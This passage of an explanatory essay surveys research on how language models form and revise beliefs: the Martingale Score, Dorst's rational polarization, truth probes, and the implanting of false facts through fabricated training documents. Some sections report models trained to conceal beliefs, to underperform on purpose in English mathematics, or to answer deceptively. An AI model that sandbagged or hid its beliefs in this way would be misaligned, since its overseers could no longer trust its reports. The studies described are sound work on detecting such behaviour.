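It is often hard to say how much weight a particular argument deserves, so one approach is to look for a pattern over many updates. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational reasoner may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. If it did expect to move in one direction, it should move that way now. Its present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property.

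If a model's credence that a patch is safe is 0.8, it should assign probability 0.68 to the test passing, which would raise its credence to 0.94, and 0.32 to the test failing, which would lower it to 0.5. Its expected credence after the test is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as before, because the fall is larger than the rise but less likely. The careless model's credence falls only to 0.67 after a failure, so its expected credence is about 0.853, an expected gain of 0.053 before the test is run.

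He and colleagues turned this property into the Martingale Score. They take a large set of questions and fit a straight line to the relation between a model's starting credence and its later change:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence + error

The score is the slope, β₁. It is positive if high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, as they would under belief entrenchment. For example, if a model gives half weight to any test result that contradicts its current view, its credence rises by 0.053 on average from a start of 0.8 and falls by 0.053 from a start of 0.2. Dividing the difference between these changes, 0.107, by the 0.6 gap between the starting credences gives a score of about 0.18. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing which patches are safe.

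### Scores for six language models

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept papers, given the abstracts and reviews. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to question its own opinion, and a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the tested model's credence at the start and at each step of its reasoning.

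With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The reported averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.103 means that if two starting credences differ by 0.5, the gap grows by about 0.05 at each step, which is small but can build up over a long chain of thought.

The three negative scores all came from paper review under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. The reported average for paper review seems to count these scores as positive. With the negative signs restored, the average is about 0.057.

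In forecasting, where the correct answers later became known, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Combinations with a score near zero did slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 0.5, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues found no such link in paper review, and suggest that conference decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

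The forecasting result matters because it connects a test of how beliefs are formed to their accuracy. But it is a correlation across combinations of models, prompts and reasoning methods, so it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors, even though the researchers controlled for several other factors. They also ignored the sign of the score when they measured the correlation, so their analysis doesn't distinguish a model that moves too far from its initial belief from one that moves too little.

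Another difficulty is that the judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to report its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", not the credence of the model that did the reasoning. A persuadable judge will drift towards the conclusion of a one-sided argument, whatever the model that wrote it believes. Other judge models and two human judges gave ratings that correlated well with GPT-4o's, but this shows only that readers react to the text in similar ways.

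### Reasoners the score misjudges

The patch example can show what the score detects. The table assumes that 80 per cent of the patches a model rates at 0.8 are safe, as are 20 per cent of those it rates at 0.2.

| How the model treats test results | Average change from 0.8 | Average change from 0.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half weight to results against its current view | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.18 |
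| Half weight to every result | +0.018 | −0.018 | 0.06 |
| Half weight to failures, whatever its current view | +0.053 | +0.036 | 0.03 |
| Ignores every result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double weight to results against its current view | −0.096 | +0.096 | −0.32 |

A model that ignores all evidence gets the same perfect score as the Bayesian, because its credence never moves, which leaves no movement to predict. The score also barely detects wishful thinking. A model that always gives failures too little weight drifts towards "safe" from any starting point, and this drift mainly affects β₀, a term in the equation that the score leaves out.

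Good reasoning can also produce a high score. Suppose a model's first guesses are too cautious. After more thought, it moves from 0.6 to 0.8 on one group of claims and from 0.4 to 0.2 on another. If 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are true, thinking has made the model more accurate and perfectly calibrated. Its score is 2, far higher than any model's in the table.

Even a model that follows Bayes' rule exactly can have this problem. Suppose it gives each patch in one group a 0.6 probability of being safe when 80 per cent of them are, and each patch in another group a 0.4 probability when only 20 per cent are. It satisfies the martingale property because the average change expected under its own credences is zero. But the score depends on how its credences actually change, and it comes out at 0.70 because the first group passes more tests than those credences predict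 and the second group passes fewer. An otherwise identical model whose starting credences matched the actual proportions of safe patches would score zero.

This could explain some of the positive scores, because a model's opening statement may be more hesitant than its knowledge warrants. He and colleagues found a small tendency for reasoning to move credences towards the correct answer. But if correcting this initial hesitancy were the whole explanation, higher scores in forecasting should not have gone with worse accuracy.

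Errors in measuring the starting credence, by contrast, lower the score. If the judge reads a credence of 0.8 as 0.9 at the start and reads it correctly at the end, the model's credence will seem to have fallen. Suppose the judge misreads every starting credence by 0.1, up or down at random. The Bayesian's score would fall from 0 to −0.10, and the score of the model that discounts contrary results would fall from 0.18 to 0.06. The effect disappears if the judge repeats the error at the end. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, and may have made them too low.

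### Whether predictable changes can be rational

The score also assumes that a rational reasoner must satisfy the martingale property. Dorst (2023) disputes this in *Rational Polarization*. People can often predict how an experience, such as going to a liberal university, will change their opinions, and Dorst argues that some of these changes are rational.

The argument depends on ambiguous evidence, evidence that a rational person should be unsure how to interpret. Suppose Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. A coin toss has determined whether it can, so she starts out 50% confident that it can. If there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it. She can be certain if she finds one, but if she doesn't, she may still feel that the letters look like a word and be unsure whether to trust that feeling. Dorst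 thinks she should then be more confident that there is a word when she has missed one than when there is none.

| What happens | Probability | Standard Bayesian credence | Dorst's rational credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Dorst's version is never less accurate than the standard one and is sometimes more accurate. But Haley can expect her credence to rise, which breaks the martingale property. In an experiment, Dorst gave one group strings that had a completion if a coin landed heads, and gave another group strings that had a completion if the coin landed tails. The first group's average credence in heads ended up at 57.7 per cent, and the second group's at 36.3 per cent. Credences diverged much less when the evidence came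 from drawing marbles out of urns, which is easier to interpret. This supports Dorst's account of how people respond to evidence, but it cannot show that they were right to respond that way.

Dorst applies the same reasoning to confirmation bias. Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word, because finding one is clear evidence but failing to find one is ambiguous. People are also better at finding flaws in evidence against their own views, so examining that evidence may be the best way to improve their accuracy. Kelly holds that people who know they examine opposing evidence more closely should correct for it. Dorst thinks they can know this and still rationally drift.

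Dorst proves that a long series of such steps can make someone almost certain of a claim they started out undecided about, and that they can predict this in advance. Each step improves their expected accuracy on the question they care about, but the whole series does not. The proof also assumes that people forget the details of their evidence along the way.

The main objection comes from *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that Haley's feeling about the letters is just another observation. She could assign a credence in advance to every combination of feeling and outcome, then update on the feeling she has. The feeling would settle the matter if it came only when there was a word, and would sometimes mislead her if it sometimes came when there wasn't one, but in either case her average credence would stay at 0.5. According to the essay,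 real people can't keep track of so many possibilities, but the resulting drift is a sign that their reasoning has fallen short.

Dorst answers that this assumes Haley can always be certain what she has observed. People can respond to a clue without being sure they have noticed it, much as they can be humble without knowing that they are.

A comment on the essay adds a betting argument. Someone buys contracts from Haley for less than a dollar in total, and together they pay a dollar however the coin lands. The argument works only if she agrees in advance to sell one of them at the price she expects to consider fair later. She could refuse, and Dorst proves that no pair of bets on fixed terms can guarantee her a loss. But her credences would still cost her money over time. If someone bought a contract on heads from her for 50 cents before each search, and one on tails afterwards at whatever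 price she then thought fair, they would pay about 92 cents on average for a certain dollar.

Both sides agree that predictable drift can lead a reasoner far from the truth, but they disagree about whether any single step was irrational. A positive Martingale Score is therefore a reason to examine a model's reasoning even if Dorst is right, but it doesn't prove that the model made a mistake at any particular step.

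Dorst also cites research in which telling people to be unbiased did little, while getting them to examine both sides equally worked better. The results for language models only partly fit this. The prompt to question their own opinions lowered the models' average score in forecasting from 0.031 to 0.018 but made little difference on the other subjects. In the same study, two copies of a model also argued opposite sides. None of the resulting scores in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but in paper review, debate produced a higher score than ordinary reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

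### Keeping or changing a first answer

He et al. studied models reasoning without new outside evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran et al. (2025) tested how models respond to advice and compared them with an ideal Bayesian.

Their main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then invented a second model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, and told Gemma that this model had agreed, disagreed or given an answer that they did not reveal. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the trials and hid it in the other half, which can't be done with people because they remember what they said.

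Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when it could not see its first answer, but in only 13.1 per cent when it could. Seeing the answer made it overconfident by 0.21 on average, even when the other model's answer was hidden and Gemma had no new information. In a simpler task, where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It then changed the answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw. It seems to have treated its own earlier choice as evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion.

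When its first answer was hidden, Gemma responded to agreement almost exactly as a Bayesian would but gave disagreement too much weight, changing its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have on average. That average is somewhat unreliable, because the correct change is close to zero when the adviser is barely better than chance, and dividing by it can produce a huge ratio. The confidence at which Gemma stopped switching to the adviser's answer is easier to interpret. A Bayesian should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

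| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60 per cent | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70 per cent | 0.70 | 0.96 |

So Gemma usually abandoned an answer it was 75 per cent sure of because an adviser no better than a coin toss disagreed.

The two faults can offset each other, which makes both harder to detect. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence was on average only 0.086 too high if it could see its first answer, but 0.30 too low if the answer was hidden. Gemma still overreacted to the adviser by a factor of about 2 when it could see its answer, but its attachment to that answer made up for most of the error. An investigator who checked only the final credences might wrongly conclude that Gemma handled disagreement better when it could see its answer.

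These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because a model can build on its first opinion when it reasons alone and still give way too easily when someone disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to a visible first answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and an overreaction to disagreement in GPT-4o. They could not measure the overreaction in o1-preview because its probabilities were not available. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, they report that both biases extend from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

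Their design avoids a weakness of some other tests. The blog post *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* (2026) notes that several benchmarks challenge a model's answers only with bad objections. A model that never changes its mind would get full marks on these benchmarks, as would one that weighs every objection carefully. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes some objections that should change the model's answer.

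Models may also give more weight to one kind of news than another, regardless of what they believed before. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models revised their estimates of a patient's risk more after signs of worsening than after matched signs of improvement. The difference was 5 percentage points for subtle evidence and 20 for strong evidence.

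Some difference of this kind is normal, because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises an estimate of 0.2 by 0.30, while evidence that divides them by 4 lowers it by only 0.14. But for moderate and strong evidence, the imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for this. In medicine, where missing a decline can be fatal, it can make sense to act on a small risk, but that doesn't justify overestimating the risk. The Martingale Score could easily miss this bias, because the bias pushes estimates in the same direction from any starting point.

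How much a model should change its credence also depends on how much evidence that credence is already based on. Suppose one programmer has written 10 patches, 8 of them safe, and another has written 1,000, 800 of them safe. A model might reasonably give each programmer's next patch a 0.8 credence of being safe. If that patch turns out to be unsafe, the first programmer's success rate falls to 0.73, while the second's hardly changes. A model that barely changed its credence in either programmer would be giving the new evidence too little weight for the first and the right weight for the second.

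*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) suggests that language models do not properly track how firmly they should hold a belief. In nine models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, how firmly a model held a belief depended on the form in which the evidence arrived and on the question used to test it. Smaller models almost ignored a stated count of past cases, while larger ones gave it too much weight. The researchers' advance predictions about what affects firmness held in five of six cases, but their predictions about the form of the effect held in only three of eight, so the details are less certain. If the general finding is right, two runs of a model could state the same credence and still respond differently to the next piece of evidence, and an investigator would have to supply that evidence to find out.

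## Whether falsehood can be read from a model's internals

Giving a model new evidence can show how firmly it holds a belief, but not whether the belief is false, because that usually depends on a fact outside the model.

Suppose developers train a model on text that ends in 2023, and the model comes to believe that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of 2024. The belief is false, because rebels overthrew Assad that December. But if the uprising had failed, the text from 2023 would have been the same.

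### The argument from identical internals

The example suggests a general argument:

1. Whether a belief about the outside world is true depends on what that world is like.
2. Two models could have identical internals but be in worlds that differ on the point in question.
3. One model's belief would then be true and the other's false.
4. By the same-internals test, internals alone therefore cannot settle whether a belief about the outside world is true.

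The second premise is easy to accept for events after the training text ends. For earlier events, it takes a more far-fetched example. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, and a model can learn this from many news reports. If officials had secretly falsified the count and nobody had noticed, the reports, and therefore the model, would have been the same.

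Internals are still useful evidence because such stories are far-fetched. A belief a model learned from mostly accurate text is probably true. But an investigator who reasons this way has to know that the text was accurate, and can't be sure of that from the weights.

Someone might object that the two models don't share a belief. Some philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that others have applied this idea to language models. If the idea is right, a model's internals determine less than the argument assumes, because they don't fully determine even what the model believes.

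### What truth probes learn

A truth probe is a probe that researchers train to separate true statements from false ones. They collect simple statements, such as "41 is smaller than 40", and label each one true or false. They then run the model on every statement and record its activations, usually at the last token. The probe gives each activation *x* a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

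Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. In one simple version, *w* is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The true and false labels used in training come from people who already know the answers, not from the model.

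In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell helped start this work with classifiers that could often detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labels by looking for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth corresponds roughly to a single direction in large models, and that pushing activations along it changes the model's judgements. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes a later concern that the method of Burns and colleagues may find whatever feature is most prominent instead of knowledge. Requiring opposite values also can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because the values would still be opposite if they were all reversed.

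Training a probe on statements labeled true or false doesn't settle whether it tracks what is true or what the model believes. On easy statements the two almost always match, so a probe that tracked either one would fit the labels. They differ only where the model is wrong, and there the activations contain the model's mistaken belief. Unless the model also represents the truth somewhere else, a probe can't detect it.

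A probe can therefore be very accurate and still be useless for finding false beliefs. Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements and is right about 950. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would match the correct labels 95 per cent of the time. But it would repeat the model's mistakes on the other 50, so it would detect none of them.

Researchers could instead train a probe to predict those errors. It might beat chance by detecting when a model is unsure, since models make more mistakes then. But it would not help with the careful model in the patch example, which gives a credence of 0.94 to each of the 68 patches that passed their tests. Four of those patches are unsafe, and the model has no information that distinguishes them from the rest.

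Even reading what a model takes to be true is difficult. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on statements without "not" classified similar statements nearly perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. The same probes were almost always wrong on negated statements between the fourth and tenth layers, and recovered only in the middle of the network. Perhaps the early layers represent whether the words in a sentence belong together, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true to the probes.

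### Readings that change when the facts do not

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether probes read truth. They trained a probe on factual yes-or-no questions using Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe's readings also reversed. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe depend less on how the model was expected to answer.

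The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually to call itself a god. Afterwards, the probe's readings were much the same for general science questions but had reversed for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Without the conversation, it answered 78 per cent of the chakra questions correctly. After the conversation, it got every one wrong but still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly.

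The facts about chakras didn't change during the conversation, so the probe cannot have been tracking them. It may not have been tracking a settled belief either. In a scripted argument between two copies of the model about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Science fiction stories affected the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its mind, although they tested only a small number of conversations.

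### False beliefs that researchers implanted

Researchers studying how probes treat false beliefs need beliefs they know to be false, and one way to get them is to implant them in a model. Slocum and colleagues, who trained the model that used an inverse cube law of gravity, worked with 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
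| Conceivable earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They implanted the facts one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by asserting the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the model's weights directly, or training the model on 40,000 fabricated documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents described a world in which the fact was true, including the fact's background and consequences.

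The researchers first tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks. For example, a model that believed cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the facts through prompts or fabricated documents used most of them in these tasks, but directly edited models did not.

Next they challenged the beliefs by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text, and having another model argue with it. Prompted models often gave up the false claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the egregious errors. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made little difference.

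Finally, they applied a standard truth probe, trained on 200 labelled statements about companies, artists, plants and other ordinary subjects, to the model's activations. For most falsehoods implanted by prompting or documents, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original truth as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious errors. An investigator who trusted the probe would have wrongly concluded that Kansas voters approved the amendment.

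The result for prompting is puzzling, because prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A prompt may change what a model believes only until something casts doubt on the belief. This would also fit the finding that telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for facts learned from documents. The readings depended on format too. When statements were written as chat, the probe often favoured the falsehood even in a model with no implanted facts.

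### What the adversarial probes detected

Standard probes are not trained on any implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues also trained adversarial probes on implanted facts with their correct labels, to find out whether any single direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

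These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the events after the training data ended and three of the five conceivable earlier events. This is roughly what we would expect from the argument from identical internals. The model had been trained on a lot of text that contradicts an inverse cube law, and a probe might detect that conflict. Its only information about the events of December 2024 came from the fabricated documents, so the falsehood had nothing to conflict with.

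The researchers then broke a probe of this kind down into features. Some responded, as expected, to conspiracy theories and false claims about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and pushed the probe towards "false". Features for "normalness", such as typical data points and cautious choices, pushed it towards "true".

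The probe results may mean that the model secretly disbelieved the implanted claims. If so, the difference the probes detected should affect what the model does. The egregious errors partly fit this interpretation, because probes caught them easily and the models could often reject them when criticising a text. But probes also caught the subtle technical errors, which models trained on documents usually failed to notice. The comparison is imperfect because the behavioural tests used the larger model. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a detectable difference need not indicate disbelief.

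Features for normalness also don't detect falsehood itself, because many true statements are strange. For the period after the training data ended, the researchers had picked newsworthy real events. These tended to be surprising, so the false versions often sounded more ordinary. In those cases, a probe that relied on normalness would favour the false version.

The features may instead reveal where the beliefs came from. The fabricated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used several of the same false facts, reports that training on documents about a narrow subject also leaves its own traces in a model's activations. Training on fewer documents or adding more unrelated text weakened these traces, but also affected how much the model's answers agreed with the false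 facts.

Slocum and colleagues included the 20 implanted truths to stop their probes from relying on such marks. When they left those truths out, the probes flagged more of the conceivable earlier events, which suggests that the precaution partly worked. But it may not have removed the effect of surprise, since documents that contradict common knowledge are more likely to call their claims unexpected. A stricter experiment would implant surprising truths alongside unsurprising falsehoods. If the probes flagged the surprising truths, they would be detecting surprise rather than falsehood.

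Another possible sign that a model was trained on falsehoods is that its internals separate true statements from false ones less clearly. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured the gap between a probe's average scores for ordinary truths and ordinary falsehoods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on a single false fact narrowed the gap from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on which of three facts was used. Training on neutral dialogues left it unchanged, but training on ordinary mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so a narrower gap doesn't show that the model has learned something false.

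### Role-play and hidden beliefs

Probe readings can also fail to match a model's behaviour. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and probed them on claims that those people would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light waves, which Darwin probably believed. They measured shifts in the probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

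Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character moved the probe's score for these falsehoods only 0.05 towards "true", and the model defended them 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training moved the score 0.12, and the model defended the falsehoods 62 per cent of the time. Training a model on bad medical advice, which can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, moved the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. The last two models defended falsehoods at similar rates, but the score moved more than twice as far in the model trained on medical advice.

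Prompting a model to play a character barely changed the readings, whereas the prompts that Slocum and colleagues used often reversed them. This may be because Slocum's prompts presented the false claim as fact, while a request to play Darwin gives a model no reason to think that the ether exists. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

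Hidden beliefs are even harder to read. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female, and used the chain of thought to confirm that the models held the belief. An existing detector that read activations scored 0.52, and one that read output probabilities scored 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe reached 0.65. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that any such test is circular, because researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if they already have some way of detecting it.

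### Contradictory beliefs

Despite the argument, a model's internals can reveal some falsehoods. If a model believes both a claim and its denial, one of the two beliefs must be false whatever the world is like. The model with the inverse cube law seems to have held two such beliefs, since it relied on the law in physics problems and rejected it when criticising a text. Without knowing any physics, an investigator could conclude that one of these beliefs was false, but could not tell which. The investigator would also have to check that both were beliefs, because a model asked to find errors may report an error that it doesn't believe is there.

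Credences can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to "the patch is safe" and 0.6 to "the patch is not safe", which add up to more than 1. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate whether or not the patch is safe. They reduce the total squared error from 0.45 to 0.405 if it is safe, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it is not. Someone who read the model's credences from its internals could therefore tell that they are less accurate than they could be, without knowing whether the patch is safe.

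A model can reason well and still hold contradictory beliefs. The careful model believes that each of its 68 passed patches is safe. It should also be about 98 per cent sure that at least one is unsafe, because small risks add up. These 69 beliefs cannot all be true, although each is reasonable.

This exception doesn't help when falsehoods are consistent with each other, because a model that has absorbed them may contain no contradiction to find. The fabricated documents were designed to be consistent in this way.

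### Truth held elsewhere in the model

A model may say something false while representing the correct answer internally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models trained to suppress certain topics. In one setting, questioning a small Qwen model uncovered 26 per cent of the relevant facts before training that encouraged honesty and 73 per cent afterwards. The honesty training data did not mention the sensitive topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

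Probes can also find the correct answer in some layers but not in others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes in settings where the model answered truthfully. When the model was being deceptive, these probes still read the correct answer from its middle layers and gave the reverse only in later layers. A probe scoring below chance is therefore not evidence that the model no longer represents the correct answer.

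If the model believes the answer it conceals, its belief is sound and its statement is a lie. If it believes both answers, its beliefs contradict each other. In either case, researchers can find both answers in the model's internals, but they need outside knowledge to tell which is true. A model trained first on propaganda and later to give accurate answers might also suppress one answer and state another, but its suppressed answer would be the false one.

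### Beliefs about the model itself

Some of a model's beliefs are about its own internals, so the facts that make them true or false are inside the model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a cosine that it had obtained by dividing the user's answer by 5. If it believed that it had computed the cosine, tracing its activations could show that it was wrong. Two models with identical internals would have done the same calculation, so this belief could not be true in one and false in the other.

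The exception also covers beliefs about how a model tends to behave. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to do badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. If that model believed that it always did its best, its weights would be enough to show that the belief was false. Such errors may be common, since the researchers found that Llama 3.3 70B did not report on itself reliably.

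False beliefs about the text a model is reading can also be detected from its internals, since a complete snapshot of its activations normally contains that text. If a test is marked as failed in a report and the model believes it is marked as passed, the snapshot can reveal the error.

Other beliefs a model has about itself depend on facts outside it. When Smith and colleagues got Gemini to accept that it was Qwen, the belief was false because of who had built the model. An exact copy of the weights made by another company would have a different history. Beliefs about whether a model is conscious are harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether consciousness depends only on what happens inside a system.

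### Mathematical claims

The number 221 is not prime in any possible world, so two identical models that believe it is prime must both be wrong. The argument from identical internals therefore does not apply to pure mathematics. But it does not follow that examining a model will reveal whether its mathematical beliefs are true.

An investigator who finds from a model's internals that it believes 221 is prime can show that the belief is false by dividing 221 by 13. This check needs no evidence about the outside world, but it works only for claims the investigator can prove or disprove.

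A high score on a truth probe doesn't prove that a claim is true. One of the false facts in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. In the larger model, training on this claim raised the probe's average score for it from 0.40 to 0.94.

Many practical claims are only partly mathematical. A model's belief that a bridge can carry a certain load could rest on correct arithmetic and a false figure for the strength of the steel.

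## Beliefs that were formed during training

A model's conclusion that a bridge can carry a load is an inferred belief, which the model works out during the run from its input and existing beliefs. The figure it uses for the strength of the steel may be a stored belief, which it learned during training and holds in its weights.

The process-based definition is harder to apply to stored beliefs. An investigator can compare the careless patch model's credence of 0.67 with the test report the model read. But when a model uses the stored figure for the steel, the run usually contains no evidence for that figure, so the investigator has to ask how training produced it.

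Training works by gradient descent. The model predicts each token of a document, a formula measures how far the predictions were from the actual text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. This repeats over a vast number of documents. No step requires the model to determine who wrote a document or whether it is true. By the time anyone uses the model, training is over, and the weights don't record the steps that produced them.

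*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) uses a miniature version of gradient descent, in which the model has a single weight and each training example is a number:

new weight = old weight − 2η × (old weight − example)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At a rate of 1/4, the weight moves halfway towards each example. Suppose 1 stands for a document that asserts a claim, 0 stands for one that denies it, and the weight starts at 0.5. If the assertion comes first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the denial comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The order of the two documents therefore determines whether the model ends up closer to asserting the claim or to denying it.

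A conclusion that depends on the order of the evidence is a sign of faulty reasoning, as Kelly argued about people. Order should have little effect on a model's beliefs in ordinary training, where each training step is tiny and the documents are mixed. The effect could be larger when developers add a batch of documents on one subject at the end, which is how they implant beliefs.

### Whether an implanted belief was badly formed

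Slocum and colleagues trained models on fabricated documents, and the models came to believe what the documents claimed, for example that Kansas voters had approved the abortion amendment. These beliefs were false, but it is less clear that the models formed them badly.

The models' beliefs followed from their evidence, since thousands of documents agreed and the models could not check the claims independently. People who watched the sun cross the sky and concluded that it circled the earth were in much the same position. The models' beliefs also depended on how plausible each claim was to begin with, as Bayes' rule requires. Slocum and colleagues report that belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that more documents helped with the most egregious claims. On most of their measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim accounted for about 60 per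 cent of the variation in how well they could implant it.

The case against the process is that a source's credibility affects what a model learns in training less than it would affect a careful reader. When the researchers rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented, or missing, the model's beliefs changed little. In another test, they started with poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making these more realistic helped much less than making them more consistent and direct.

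Learning from repetition is a clearer fault. With the amount of training held fixed, the researchers could use far fewer documents and repeat each one more often without weakening the more plausible beliefs. A careful reader learns almost nothing from the twentieth reading of an article, but gradient descent adjusts the weights every time. If an article is twice as likely to exist when its claim is true, ten independent articles should multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten readings of one article should only double them. Variety did matter for less plausible claims. Belief in one egregious falsehood fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones.

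The 40,000 documents were not independent, since a language model wrote them all from a single description of an invented world. The trained model had no direct way to detect this. But Slocum and colleagues also found that implanting beliefs still works on models with knowledge of the technique, and a reader who knew about it would have some reason to be suspicious if many documents on one subject suddenly appeared.

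Neither side is right about every implanted belief. For the uprising in Syria, the fabricated documents were the model's only evidence, so it was reasonable to believe them, though perhaps not so confidently, and the fault is mainly in the belief's content. For the inverse cube law, a careful reader would have asked why every physics textbook contradicted the new documents, so the process is at fault as well as the content.

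If training on fabricated documents is a faulty way to learn a falsehood, it is just as faulty for learning a truth of the same kind. So under the process-based definition, some of the true beliefs the researchers implanted would also be distorted.

### Frequent claims and reliable-looking claims

Slocum and colleagues cite two earlier findings about how models resolve conflicts in their training data. Kang and Choi (2023) found that models are influenced by how often each claim appears, and Krasheninnikov and others found that they are influenced by how trustworthy its source looks. Later work supports both findings.

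*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to recall a fact the more often it appears in the training text. That alone is not a fault, since people also remember what they hear often. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training still favours the truth when true answers appear no more often than false ones. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution.

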